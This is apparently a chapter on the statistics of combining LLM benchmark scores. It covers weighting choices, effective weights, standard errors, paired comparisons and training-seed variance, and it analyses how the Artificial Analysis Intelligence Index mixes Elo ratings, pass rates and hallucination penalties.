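If every question counts equally, MMLU's 14,042 questions get 90.4% of the weight, GSM8K's 1,319 problems get 8.5%, and HumanEval's 164 problems get 1.1%. A model that went from solving no HumanEval problems to solving all of them would gain about one point. It would gain 33 points in a macro-average, which weights the three benchmarks equally and so counts one HumanEval problem as much as 86 MMLU questions.

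A test's length has little to do with its importance. MMLU is long because students could copy questions from practice exams, and HumanEval is short because its problems were all written by hand. This is a good reason not to pool the items, which would weight each test by its length, but it doesn't show that equal weights are right.

The same choice comes up inside MMLU. The Law group in the SMoRA table combines professional law (1,534 questions) and international law (121 questions). Several of the Law scores don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 1,655, so Zhao and colleagues probably averaged the two subject scores instead of pooling the questions. In that case, each international law question counts almost 13 times as much as each professional law question.

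### Effective weight

Tests with equal weights can still have very unequal influence. Suppose all models score between 80% and 82% on one test and between 20% and 60% on another. In the average of the two, the first test can separate models by at most one point and the second by up to 20, so the second will nearly always decide the ranking.

The effective weight of a test is how much it actually moves the differences between models. One way to measure it is to split the variance of the composite into a part for each test:

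$$\text{effective weight of test } j = \frac{w_j \, \text{Cov}(s_j, C)}{\text{Var}(C)}$$

The covariance is large if the models differ widely on the test and the test ranks them in much the same order as the composite. The parts add up to 100%. For the eight methods in the SMoRA table, where each column has a stated weight of 16.7%, they are:

| Column | Lowest and highest score | Effective weight |
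|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 38.53 to 41.70 | 7% |
| Law | 38.41 to 45.35 | 14% |
| Medical | 34.35 to 44.61 | 25% |
| GSM8K | 26.46 to 34.95 | 25% |
| HumanEval pass@1 | 15.24 to 18.90 | 11% |
| HumanEval pass@10 | 25.00 to 35.37 | 18% |

The full MMLU test has the least influence on the average, although it has the most items. Medical, which consists of 710 of the same questions, has more than three times as much influence. Pass@10 has the widest range of scores but only the third-largest effective weight, because it ranks the methods differently from the average. For example, MoE-Top1 comes last on average but ties for third place on pass@10. Adding a ninth method would change all these weights, since they depend on the models being compared as well as the tests.

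### Taking the SMoRA average apart

Three of the six columns use MMLU questions, so MMLU has half the stated weight. Two columns use the same 164 HumanEval problems, and one uses GSM8K. Each HumanEval problem therefore counts as much as 171 MMLU questions from outside the Law and Medical groups.

SMoRA's average is 36.66 and LoRA-64's is 35.24, a lead of 1.42 points. Dividing the gap in each column by six shows where the lead comes from:

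| Column | SMoRA minus LoRA-64 | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval pass@10 | +5.49 | +0.92 |
| Law | +3.41 | +0.57 |
| MMLU | +0.25 | +0.04 |
| GSM8K | +0.15 | +0.03 |
| HumanEval pass@1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medical | −0.80 | −0.13 |

Pass@10 and Law together account for slightly more than the whole lead. Each is a second score from a test that already has a column, and the two methods are almost level on the first scores, pass@1 and MMLU. In an average of the other four columns, LoRA-64 leads by 0.10.

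The simplest way to remove the overlap is to give each of the three tests one column. HumanEval can then enter as pass@1 or as pass@10. Here are both versions next to the published average, with a micro-average for comparison:

| Method | Published | Three tests, pass@1 | Three tests, pass@10 | All items pooled, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMoRA | 36.66 | 31.85 | 37.34 | 40.89 |
| LoRA-64 | 35.24 | 31.72 | 35.38 | 40.65 |
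| MoSLoRA | 34.63 | 30.87 | 34.93 | 39.82 |
| MoE-Soft | 33.79 | 28.75 | 33.79 | 40.18 |
| SMEAR | 32.59 | 28.35 | 31.80 | 39.34 |
| HydraLoRA | 32.41 | 28.18 | 32.24 | 40.05 |
| MoE-Top2 | 31.82 | 28.85 | 32.10 | 38.93 |
| MoE-Top1 | 30.68 | 26.95 | 31.83 | 37.27 |

SMoRA comes first every time, but its lead over LoRA-64 is 0.13 points with pass@1 and 1.96 with pass@10. The middle of the table is much less stable. MoE-Top2 rises from seventh in the published average to fourth in the pass@1 version, where GSM8K, its best test relative to the others, has an effective weight of 62%. SMEAR drops from fifth to last in the pass@10 version because that version omits Law, the only column in which SMEAR comes first.

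The same problem arises when other evaluations run one dataset in several ways. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three versions of the science test ARC-Challenge, including one in Italian. It aggregated results by dataset, which presumably stops ARC-Challenge from counting three times.

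### Four maths tests out of six

Tests can also overlap in content without sharing any items. Papers on multi-agent systems often average MMLU, HumanEval and four sets of maths word problems: GSM8K, MultiArith, SVAMP and AQuA. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *HyperAgent*, used this set to compare 28 ways of getting answers from GPT-4. Mathematics has two-thirds of the weight in their average. Averaging the four maths scores first, and then averaging the three domains, reduces this to a third:

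| Method | MMLU | Mean of four maths tests | HumanEval | Published average | Average by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperAgent | 86.50 | 92.92 | 92.40 | 91.77 | 90.61 |
| G-Designer | 84.25 | 89.93 | 88.72 | 88.78 | 87.63 |
| PHP | 83.45 | 90.66 | 82.96 | 88.17 | 85.69 |
| GPTSwarm | 83.98 | 88.04 | 88.49 | 87.44 | 86.84 |
| DyLAN | 80.16 | 86.00 | 89.70 | 85.64 | 85.29 |
| GPT-4 alone | 82.14 | 84.02 | 71.68 | 81.65 | 79.28 |

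PHP, which feeds a model's earlier answers back to it as hints, is good at maths and much weaker at code. It falls from fifth to ninth, and GPTSwarm overtakes it. DyLAN, which is stronger at code than at maths, rises from sixteenth to twelfth.

HyperAgent leads G-Designer by three points under both weighting schemes, because its margins are similar in all three domains. Its lead over GPT-4 alone grows from 10.1 points in the published average to 11.3 in the average by domain. Maths accounts for most of the lead in the published average (5.9 points), and HumanEval for most of it in the average by domain (6.9 points).

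Four maths tests measure mathematical skill more precisely than one, so discarding three of them would be a mistake. Averaging within domains first keeps this extra precision without giving maths extra weight. The reported scores can also be inconsistent. *HyperAgent* gives its MMLU score as 88.50% in the introduction and 86.50% in the table, and its GSM8K score as 95.07% in the abstract and 96.57% in the table. These differences are as large as many of the gaps between methods.

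### The standard error of a percentage

So far this section has treated every score as exact. A model would get a somewhat different score on another 164 programming problems of the same kind, and the standard error is the typical size of this chance error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines that the items are a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. If a model would get a share $p$ of that population right, the derivation takes three steps:

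1. One item scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Its variance is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$.
2. Variances of independent items add up, so the total number of correct answers on $n$ items has variance $np(1-p)$.
3. The score is that total divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$.

The square root of the result is the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

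SMoRA's pass@1 is 18.90% on 164 problems, which gives $\sqrt{0.189 \times 0.811 / 164} = 0.031$, or 3.1 points. The standard errors for its other scores are:

| Column | Items | SMoRA's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 41.70 | 0.4 |
| Law | 1,655 | 45.20 | 2.3 |
| Medical | 710 | 43.81 | 1.9 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 34.95 | 1.3 |
| HumanEval pass@1 | 164 | 18.90 | 3.1 |
| HumanEval pass@10 | 164 | 35.37 | 3.7 |

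The figures for Law and Medical assume that Zhao and colleagues averaged the subject scores. Under that assumption, the 121 international law questions determine half of the Law score, so Law has a larger standard error than GSM8K despite having more questions. Eight of those questions could account for almost all of SMoRA's 3.41-point lead over LoRA-64 on Law.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For SMoRA's pass@1, the interval runs from about 13% to 25%, which includes every other method's score in the table.

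People use the 164 problems in HumanEval to find out how well a model writes short programs in general, so the choice of problems is a source of error. Some researchers might object that they care only about the items in the test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts this objection for a driving test with published questions or for a famous unsolved problem, but it doesn't fit how people use HumanEval.

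The formula also assumes the items are independent. In one reading test that Miller examined, 9,622 questions shared 588 passages, and allowing for this made the standard error three times as large. Ten attempts at the same HumanEval problem are also not independent, so 1,640 attempts are not equivalent to 1,640 separate problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

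Very small tests are now common in these averages. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) averaged nine benchmarks, three of which were maths contests with only 30 problems each. With one of the two underlying models, its multi-agent system scored 75.01 and the closest rival scored 71.83. The new system solved one more problem than the rival on each of the three contests, and those three problems account for 1.1 points of the 3.2-point gap.

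### The standard error of an average

If the errors on different tests are independent, the standard error of a weighted average is

$$\text{SE}(C) = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 \, \text{SE}_j^2}$$

For SMoRA's average of MMLU, GSM8K and pass@1, this gives

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\sqrt{0.42^2 + 1.31^2 + 3.06^2} = 1.1 \text{ points}$$

HumanEval contributes 83% of the average's sampling variance, and MMLU contributes less than 2%. The average is more precise than the HumanEval score but much less precise than the MMLU score.

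For this reason, Wang argues that directly averaging MMLU and HumanEval probably gives worse results than using MMLU alone. That is true if both tests measure the same ability and the aim is to detect which model has more of it. Someone who also wants to know how well a model programs can't learn that from MMLU, however precise it is.

Wang's alternative is to divide the gap between two models on each test by the standard error of that gap. The result, $z_j$, is also called a z-score, but it compares the gap with chance error and not with the spread between models. The combined score is

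$$\bar{z} = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}}$$

with equal weights as the default. By convention, a value beyond 1.96 counts as statistically significant. Using Wang's rule of thumb for the standard errors, which the next part explains, SMoRA's lead over LoRA-64 on the three tests has a combined z-score of about 0.4 with pass@1 and 1.3 with pass@10.

Overlapping columns break the assumption of independence. If SMoRA happened to get an easy set of programming problems, both its HumanEval scores are too high. The variance of the average then needs an extra term for each pair of columns:

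$$\text{SE}(C)^2 = \sum_j w_j^2 \, \text{SE}_j^2 + 2\sum_{j<k} w_j w_k \, \rho_{jk} \, \text{SE}_j \, \text{SE}_k$$

Here $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between the errors in columns $j$ and $k$. It would be about 0.65 for pass@1 and pass@10 if the single attempt was one of the ten. The correlations between MMLU and its two subject groups matter much less, because most MMLU questions belong to neither. The extra terms raise the standard error of SMoRA's published average from 1.0 to 1.2 points, so having six columns makes the average look better supported than it is.

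### Comparing two models on the same items

The simplest way to get the standard error of a gap between two models is to treat their scores as independent:

$$\text{SE}(A-B) = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

This gives 1.7 points for the gap between SMoRA's average and LoRA-64's, more than the 1.42-point lead. By the same standard, SMoRA's leads of 4.1 to 6.0 points over the bottom four methods are too large for the choice of items to explain.

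But the methods all answered the same items, so an easy set of problems would have helped both SMoRA and LoRA-64. A paired comparison takes this into account by looking at the difference on each item. Miller gives the resulting standard error as

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B\,\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual items. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for the two averages falls from 1.7 to 1.2. The 95% interval for SMoRA's lead then runs from −0.9 to 3.7 points. The lead would become significant at a correlation of about 0.8, which is conceivable for two fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model. The published totals don't reveal the correlation.

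The pass@10 gap is easier to examine because it consists of whole problems. SMoRA solved 58 and LoRA-64 solved 49, a difference of nine. The problems that both solved, or that neither solved, say nothing about which is better. The sign test looks only at the rest and asks how often a fair coin would produce such a lopsided split:

| Solved only by SMoRA | Solved only by LoRA-64 | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
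|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 13 | 4 | 4.9% |
| 22 | 13 | 18% |

All three rows are consistent with the published scores. The gap is significant at the 5% level only if the two methods disagreed on 17 problems or fewer.

Wang's results suggest that the two models disagreed on more problems. Wang compared over a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single model's score. For pass@10, this implies roughly 36 disagreements, close to the last row. The rule comes from tests scored one answer at a time, so it may not hold exactly for ten attempts. If it does, a study would need about 600 programming problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5.5 points.

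Miller uses two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to illustrate the danger of counting wins. Dreadnought beats Galleon by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on a multilingual maths test, loses by 2.5 on MATH, and has the higher average. But MATH has 5,000 problems, and in a paired analysis Galleon's win there is the only statistically significant result.

Researchers who have the result for every item can skip most of this algebra with the bootstrap. A program randomly draws a new set of items from each test, with repeats allowed, and recalculates both models' averages. After a few thousand rounds, the standard deviation of the differences between the two averages gives the standard error. Each round must use the same draw for both models and for any columns that share items. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* recommends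 the bootstrap for averages across tasks, along with statistical models that estimate all the tasks together. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons.

### Repeated answers

A model that samples its answers can also get a different score on the same items. Wang calls this prediction noise, and the error from the choice of items data noise. Their variances add up to the total:

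$$\text{Var}(A) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_x\big(\text{E}[A \mid x]\big)}_{\text{data noise}} + \underbrace{\text{E}_x\big(\text{Var}[A \mid x]\big)}_{\text{prediction noise}}$$

where $x$ is the item. The formula $p(1-p)/n$ already includes both when the model answers each item once.

Averaging several answers per item reduces prediction noise but leaves data noise alone. Miller works out the effect when item difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two answers per item cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. In a paired comparison the benefit can be greater, because similar models find the same items hard and much of the data noise cancels. For a model that solves half of HumanEval, Wang gives the smallest difference that would count as significant:

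| Comparison | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers per problem | 2 to 4 points |

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 as a lower-compute way to reduce noise. The model then gives the same answer every time, so it may always get right an item it used to get right 60% of the time, and always fail one it used to get right 40% of the time. This would increase the differences between items. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of code reasoning, support this. Most of the noise was data noise at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, but the total was about the same.

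Running a model several times shows only the prediction noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the standard deviation between runs is typically 0.22 points on MMLU and 1.48 on the much shorter GPQA. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that changing only the random seed moved scores by up to 15 points on contests with 30 or 40 problems.

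### Variation between training runs

Zhao and colleagues are comparing training methods, so chance in training also affects their results. Training starts from random numbers and goes through the data in random order, so a second SMoRA model trained in the same way would have different weights and different scores. Adding test items or using a paired comparison would not show how large this effect is.

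*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured the variation between LoRA runs that differed only in the seed, which sets the starting values of the matrix $A$ and the order of the data. The variation was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar implies. Wang found that the size of this variation depends on the test. Models that differed only in their training seed showed statistically significant differences more often than chance would predict on one question-answering test, and less often on another. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), which studied 13 benchmarks including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, concludes that a change in training should count as an improvement only if the gain is larger than the variation between seeds.

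Suppose the six-column average varies by one point between training runs. Even if SMoRA and LoRA-64 were equally good, single runs of each would typically differ by 1.4 points, which is as large as SMoRA's whole lead. With five runs of each method, the typical difference between their means would fall to 0.6 points.

The learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, can matter even more. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) fine-tuned models on maths problems at many learning rates. At a very low rate, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.06% on GSM8K and ordinary LoRA scored 52.82%. When each method used its best rate, ordinary LoRA beat most of the variants. (The study averaged HumanEval over eight runs because the test is small.) *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared ten LoRA methods and also found that ordinary LoRA often matched or beat the others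 after proper tuning. If Zhao and colleagues used a learning rate that happened to suit SMoRA better than LoRA-64, repeating the runs would reproduce the same misleading result.

The best evidence for a real advantage comes from their other experiments. On 48 language tasks from FLAN-v2, a larger collection, SMoRA beat LoRA-64 by 1.0 points with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and by 0.8 with the 13-billion-parameter version. On DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, it led 14.00 to 12.09. Four small leads are more convincing than one. However, the researchers chose eight active ranks after finding that eight worked best on the FLAN-v2 tasks, which probably raises SMoRA's scores there a little.

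SMoRA is therefore more likely than not to be slightly better than LoRA-64, but the 1.42-point lead doesn't establish it. The evidence that SMoRA beats the weakest methods is much stronger. On GSM8K, for instance, it beat HydraLoRA by 7.8 points, more than four times the standard error of the difference. Zhao and colleagues also claim, more modestly, that SMoRA performs comparably to LoRA-64 while using only eight of its 64 ranks at a time. The scores fit that claim well, although with an interval from −0.9 to 3.7 points, either method could still be better.

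## How the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index mixes unlike metrics

All six columns of the SMoRA table are percentages. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular ranking of AI models, also includes a chess-style rating and a score that rises when a model declines to answer. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis publishes the weights and the conversion formula, so anyone can calculate how much a given result contributes to the index.

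### Nine tests in four categories

Version 5.0.1 has been in use since November 2026. It combines nine tests in four categories, each with 25% of the weight:

| Category | Test | Items | What enters the index | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 91 | Elo rating, converted | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (workflows across business apps) | 657 | share of objectives completed, or 0 after any violation | 5% |
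| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (tasks based on long documents) | 100 | share of attempts that meet every criterion | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source software) | 132 | rubric score, or 0 if a blocking check fails | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 66 | pass@1 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows) | 70 | pass@1 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset (research-level physics) | 40 | pass@1 | 10% |
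| General | AA-Omniscience (factual recall) | 3,000 | accuracy | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | the same 3,000 | 1 minus the hallucination rate | 5% |
| General | HLE-Diamond (expert-level questions) | 1,000 | pass@1 | 10% |

Under several of these rules, a model can do good work and still score 0. Each task in AutomationBench-AA has objectives the model must achieve and guardrails it must not break. For example, if a task has five objectives and a guardrail against emailing customers who have opted out, a model that completes four objectives without breaking the guardrail scores 80%, while one that completes all five but emails one of those customers scores 0.

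GDP.pdf is stricter still because it gives no partial credit. It has 1,275 marking criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 per task, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. If a model met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only 26% of its attempts. The best score when version 5.0 came out was 33%, which would mean meeting about 92% of the criteria, again assuming independence. Artificial Analysis also calculates the average share of criteria met, but the index doesn't use that figure. If it used it in place of the pass rate, the same answers could add more than four points to the index instead of fewer than two.

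The choice of questions has a similar effect. CritPt v2 has 70 physics problems, but the index drops the 30 that seven frontier models solved on all five attempts and uses only the other 40. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports scores of 72% for GPT-6 Astra and 61% for Claude Opus 5.5 on these 40. If both models also solve all 30 dropped problems, they score about 84% and 78% on the full set. In that case, dropping the easy problems widens the gap from about 6 points to 11, which has the same effect on the ranking as giving the full test 75% more weight.

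### What 100 Elo points are worth

Elo ratings come from chess, where they predict how often one player will beat another. If A has rating $R_A$ and B has rating $R_B$, the usual formula for A's chance of winning is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A rating lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. A program estimates the ratings by looking for the set that best fits the recorded wins and losses. Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so someone has to fix one rating to give the scale a starting point.

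In AA-Briefcase, the "games" are comparisons between two models' submissions for the same office task. One set of comparisons covers the quality of the analysis and another covers presentation. A language model drawn from a panel of three picks the better submission or declares a tie. The panel has one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to limit favouritism towards a judge's own model family. A third part of the rating comes from pass-or-fail checks, which Artificial Analysis converts into head-to-head matches. The company then combines all three parts into one Elo rating, scaled so that GPT-5.5 at medium effort scores 1000.

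The index needs a number between 0 and 1, so Artificial Analysis converts the rating $R$ with

$$\text{clamp}\left(\frac{R-500}{2000}\right)$$

where "clamp" means that results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so GPT-5.5 gets 3.75 of the 15 available points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating when version 5.0 came out, at 1812, which is worth 9.84 points.

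An extra 100 Elo points add $15 \times 100/2000 = 0.75$ points to the index. A model would gain the same amount by raising its score 5 percentage points on FrontierCode, 7.5 on HLE-Diamond or 15 on GDP.pdf.

It is hard to see what would justify this exchange rate. Artificial Analysis explains that the fixed range of 500 to 2500 keeps contributions stable, and that it may change the settings later so that the test still separates models as they improve. Those are sensible practical aims, but they don't show that winning 64% of comparisons against a rival is as impressive as solving 5% more of the coding tasks. With a range of 1,000 points instead of 2,000, each Elo point would count double, just as if AA-Briefcase had twice the weight. (The 500 only sets the zero point, so it doesn't affect the gaps between models unless a rating falls outside the range.)

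The conversion also gives every 100 Elo points the same weight, although equal Elo gains multiply the odds of winning by the same factor but don't raise the win rate by the same amount. Against GPT-5.5, which is rated 1000, a model rated 1400 should win 91% of comparisons and a model rated 1800 should win 99%. The first 400 points above GPT-5.5 therefore raise the win rate by 41 percentage points and the next 400 raise it by 8, but each 400-point gain adds three points to the index.

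The method of fitting the ratings also affects the index. AA-Briefcase v1.1 differs from the first version only in the statistical model used to fit the ratings, which now allows for unreliable judges. The order of the models stayed largely the same, but the ratings shifted, and the conversion carries such shifts into the index even though no model has redone any tasks.

Elo ratings can also move when new models join, because the program fits all the ratings together. If a model entered at 1500 and a later fit put it at 1470, it would lose 0.2 index points without having changed. Artificial Analysis prevents this by freezing the rating used in the index when it adds the model. The frozen rating can then differ from the published one, which is why Raschka (2026), who displays index scores in a gallery of model designs, warns readers not to recalculate the total from the published test results.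 Two models' frozen ratings may also come from fits made months apart, so a small difference between them may not match the latest ratings.

### The price of a wrong answer

AA-Omniscience asks factual questions and lets the model say that it doesn't know. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model fails to answer correctly. Leaving aside partly correct answers, it is

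$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{declined}}$$

Suppose a model knows half the answers and would be right 20% of the time if it guessed the rest. These are its results if it guesses on all, half or none of the questions it doesn't know:

| Guesses on | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 60% | 100% | 6.0 + 0.0 = 6.0 |
| half | 55% | 44% | 5.5 + 2.8 = 8.3 |
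| none | 50% | 0% | 5.0 + 5.0 = 10.0 |

The model has the same knowledge in every row, but it can gain four points by declining to answer instead of guessing when it doesn't know. If accuracy had all 15% of the weight, guessing would score 9 points and declining 7.5. The two would tie if accuracy had about 13.6% of the weight and non-hallucination 1.4%. The actual split of 10% and 5% therefore clearly favors models that decline.

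The preference is stronger than it looks. Let $k$ be the share of answers a model knows and $g$ its success rate when it guesses. Guessing everything beats declining everything else if

$$10\,[k + (1-k)g] > 10k + 5$$

which simplifies to $(1-k)g > 0.5$. A model that knows at least half the answers can't meet this condition, however good its guesses are. For example, a model that knows 80% and would guess the rest with 90% success gets 9.8 points for answering everything and 13 for declining whenever it is unsure. Most users would probably prefer to hear those answers.

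This happens because the hallucination rate is calculated only over questions that the model didn't get right. If a model answers 2,970 of the 3,000 questions correctly, all five non-hallucination points depend on how it handles the other 30. A model that declines every question gets five points, the same as one that answers half the questions correctly and the other half incorrectly.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score for the same test, which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. A guess raises the expected net score whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, regardless of how many other questions the model gets right. The model with 90% success would score 96 by answering everything and 80 by declining to guess.

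In Latent Space's podcast interview *Artificial Analysis* (2026), company co-founder Micah Hill-Smith says that almost every earlier test counted only correct answers, so models gained nothing by answering "I don't know". Artificial Analysis wanted to change that. His co-founder George Cameron adds that hallucination isn't always bad, since some physicists turn up a model's temperature to get strange ideas from it.

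The founders also reported that accuracy on AA-Omniscience closely tracked a model's total number of parameters, while the hallucination rate did not correlate strongly with general intelligence. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy jumped but the hallucination rate hardly changed. Cameron thinks the hallucination rate depends on how a company trains its models after the initial stage. The 15% weight for AA-Omniscience thus combines a measure of how much a model knows with a measure of how its makers trained it to behave.

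The same company sets other prices for a wrong answer elsewhere. It has separate indexes for six professions or fields, whose weights, Artificial Analysis explains, reflect how often each capability comes up in real tasks. If the model in the table above had the same record on each field's questions, and if the knowledge component is plain accuracy, the results would be:

| Index | Weight of knowledge | Weight of non-hallucination | Points if it guesses | Points if it declines |
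|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 30% | 15% | 18.0 | 30.0 |
| Finance & Accounting | 25% | 15% | 15.0 | 27.5 |
| Healthcare & Medical | 25% | 10% | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Strategy & Ops | 25% | 5% | 15.0 | 17.5 |
| Engineering | 30% | none | 18.0 | 15.0 |
| Economics | 30% | none | 18.0 | 15.0 |

The scoring rewards declining to answer most in a model for lawyers, which is reasonable because an invented court case can do serious harm. But it rewards guessing in a model for engineers, where made-up facts almost certainly do harm too. How often a task comes up is also a poor guide to how much harm a mistake in it does.

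Artificial Analysis (2026) took another approach in its Decision Index, which scores correctness and confidence together on each question. Right answers score between 50 and 100 and wrong answers between 0 and 50, with the model's confidence determining where the score falls within each range. A confident mistake scores lower than a hesitant one, and the penalty for a mistake doesn't depend on how many other questions the model missed.

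### New versions, new units

The first version of the index appeared in January 2024. Hill-Smith says in the interview that today's models would saturate it, because tasks such as writing HumanEval's Python functions have become trivial. Artificial Analysis has replaced tests ever since. These are the main changes since the start of 2026:

| Version | Start | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 (a maths contest), LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | GDPval-AA (work from 44 occupations), AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
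| 4.1 | June | IFBench (following instructions) | newer versions of three tests |
| 4.2 | September | GPQA Diamond (science) | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf |
| 4.3 | September | τ³-Banking (customer service) | AutomationBench-AA |
| 5.0 | October | GDPval-AA, SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR (long documents), Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond |

Version 4.0 dropped three tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing, as VentureBeat noted. Besides replacing saturated tests, Artificial Analysis has moved to tests with private questions or answers, because labs can train towards public questions. The combined weight of these private tests doubled to 40% in version 4.2 and rose to 60% in version 5.0.

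The category weights also changed. Version 4.0 weighted the four categories at 25% each. Version 4.1 raised tasks in which the model acts as an agent to 34% and lowered general knowledge to 18%, and version 5.0 returned to 25% each.

As a result, scores from different versions aren't comparable. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six labs with a model above 50, including Z AI with GLM-5.2 at 51. When version 5.0 came out in October, Z AI's newer GLM-5.3 scored 32, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had models above 50.

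Subtracting a constant can't fix this, because the size of a point also changed. GPT-6.1 Sol has several effort settings, which control how long it works on an answer. Its scores at the lowest and highest settings were 10 points apart in version 4.3 and 20 points apart in version 5.0. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the gap grew from 20 points to 29. Since one gap doubled and the other grew by less than half, no single linear formula converts old scores into new ones. The gap between the best model and the best open-weights model also grew, from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5.0. That increase comes from the new tests and is little evidence of whether open models lost ground that autumn.

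Small updates can also matter. In version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the language models that grade three of the tests and updated a fourth test. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by only one point when version 5.0 came out.

In its announcement of version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had deliberately held back updates to keep the index stable during several major model launches. But the company eventually has to remove saturated tests, so it can't keep the index both stable and relevant. Older models also don't get a new score until they are run on the new tests. Of the 110 models in Raschka's gallery on 2 November 2026, only 15 had a total for version 5.0. Raschka keeps scores from the two versions in separate fields and records the date of each download.

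### The case for one number

Hill-Smith calls the index the "best single number to look at for how smart the models are", but says it doesn't tell the whole story, so Artificial Analysis also publishes the separate results. One argument for the index is that AI companies' own figures are hard to compare. Hill-Smith gives the example of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which beat GPT-4 on MMLU with the help of 32 specially prepared worked examples. Artificial Analysis runs all the models itself under the same rules, and uses accounts that labs can't identify to check that the labs haven't supplied a special version for testing.

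The index's users often build products from several models and switch between them, so they need a quick way to make a shortlist. The weights don't have to be exactly right for that, because a model that trails by 25 points is unlikely to catch up under any sensible weights.

The blogger datamager admires Artificial Analysis's work but objects that the index can't be used to track progress over time. The top score was 69 in August 2025 and 61 about a year later, although the models had clearly improved. One version change cut models' scores by up to half. A scale that links old and new tests, as explained in a later section, would avoid such resets. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index for this purpose alongside version 5.0.

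A total also hides what a model is good at. In Raschka's gallery, Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, with 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science. A company that wants help with spreadsheets would care more about the first of those two scores, and a physics laboratory about the second. A model's total can also vary with its effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest. Raschka adds that readers can't tell from two totals alone whether they differ because of the models' design, their training data or the time they spend on each answer.

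Small leads deserve particular caution. Hill-Smith said in January that the company repeats its tests often enough to know a model's index to within one point, with 95% confidence. But repeats don't reduce the data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, so a model that solves 59% of them has a standard error of up to 5.9 percentage points, or 0.9 points on the index. Combining the standard errors of all the tests except AA-Briefcase gives up to about 1.5 index points for a leading model. The gap between two models has a similar standard error by Wang's rule of thumb, so Claude Opus 5.5's one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra could easily be chance.

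Hill-Smith thinks the biggest problem is that labs work towards whatever people measure. Models have become exceptional at competition maths, for example, without improving as much at the work people want done. Private questions stop a lab from training on the answers, but the lab can still concentrate on that kind of task. Hill-Smith sees no remedy except to keep building new tests. That is difficult, and Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field knows much better how to raise scores than how to create meaningful tests at the frontier.

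Nissim and colleagues reported the sub-tasks of their Italian project, CALAMITA, separately, so nobody had to decide how much of one metric makes up for a loss on another. Adding a task later would also leave every published result unchanged. This works well for researchers who want to know where four models succeed and fail in Italian. Someone who has to choose one of the four still needs to weigh the sub-tasks against each other, without any published weights to examine or dispute.

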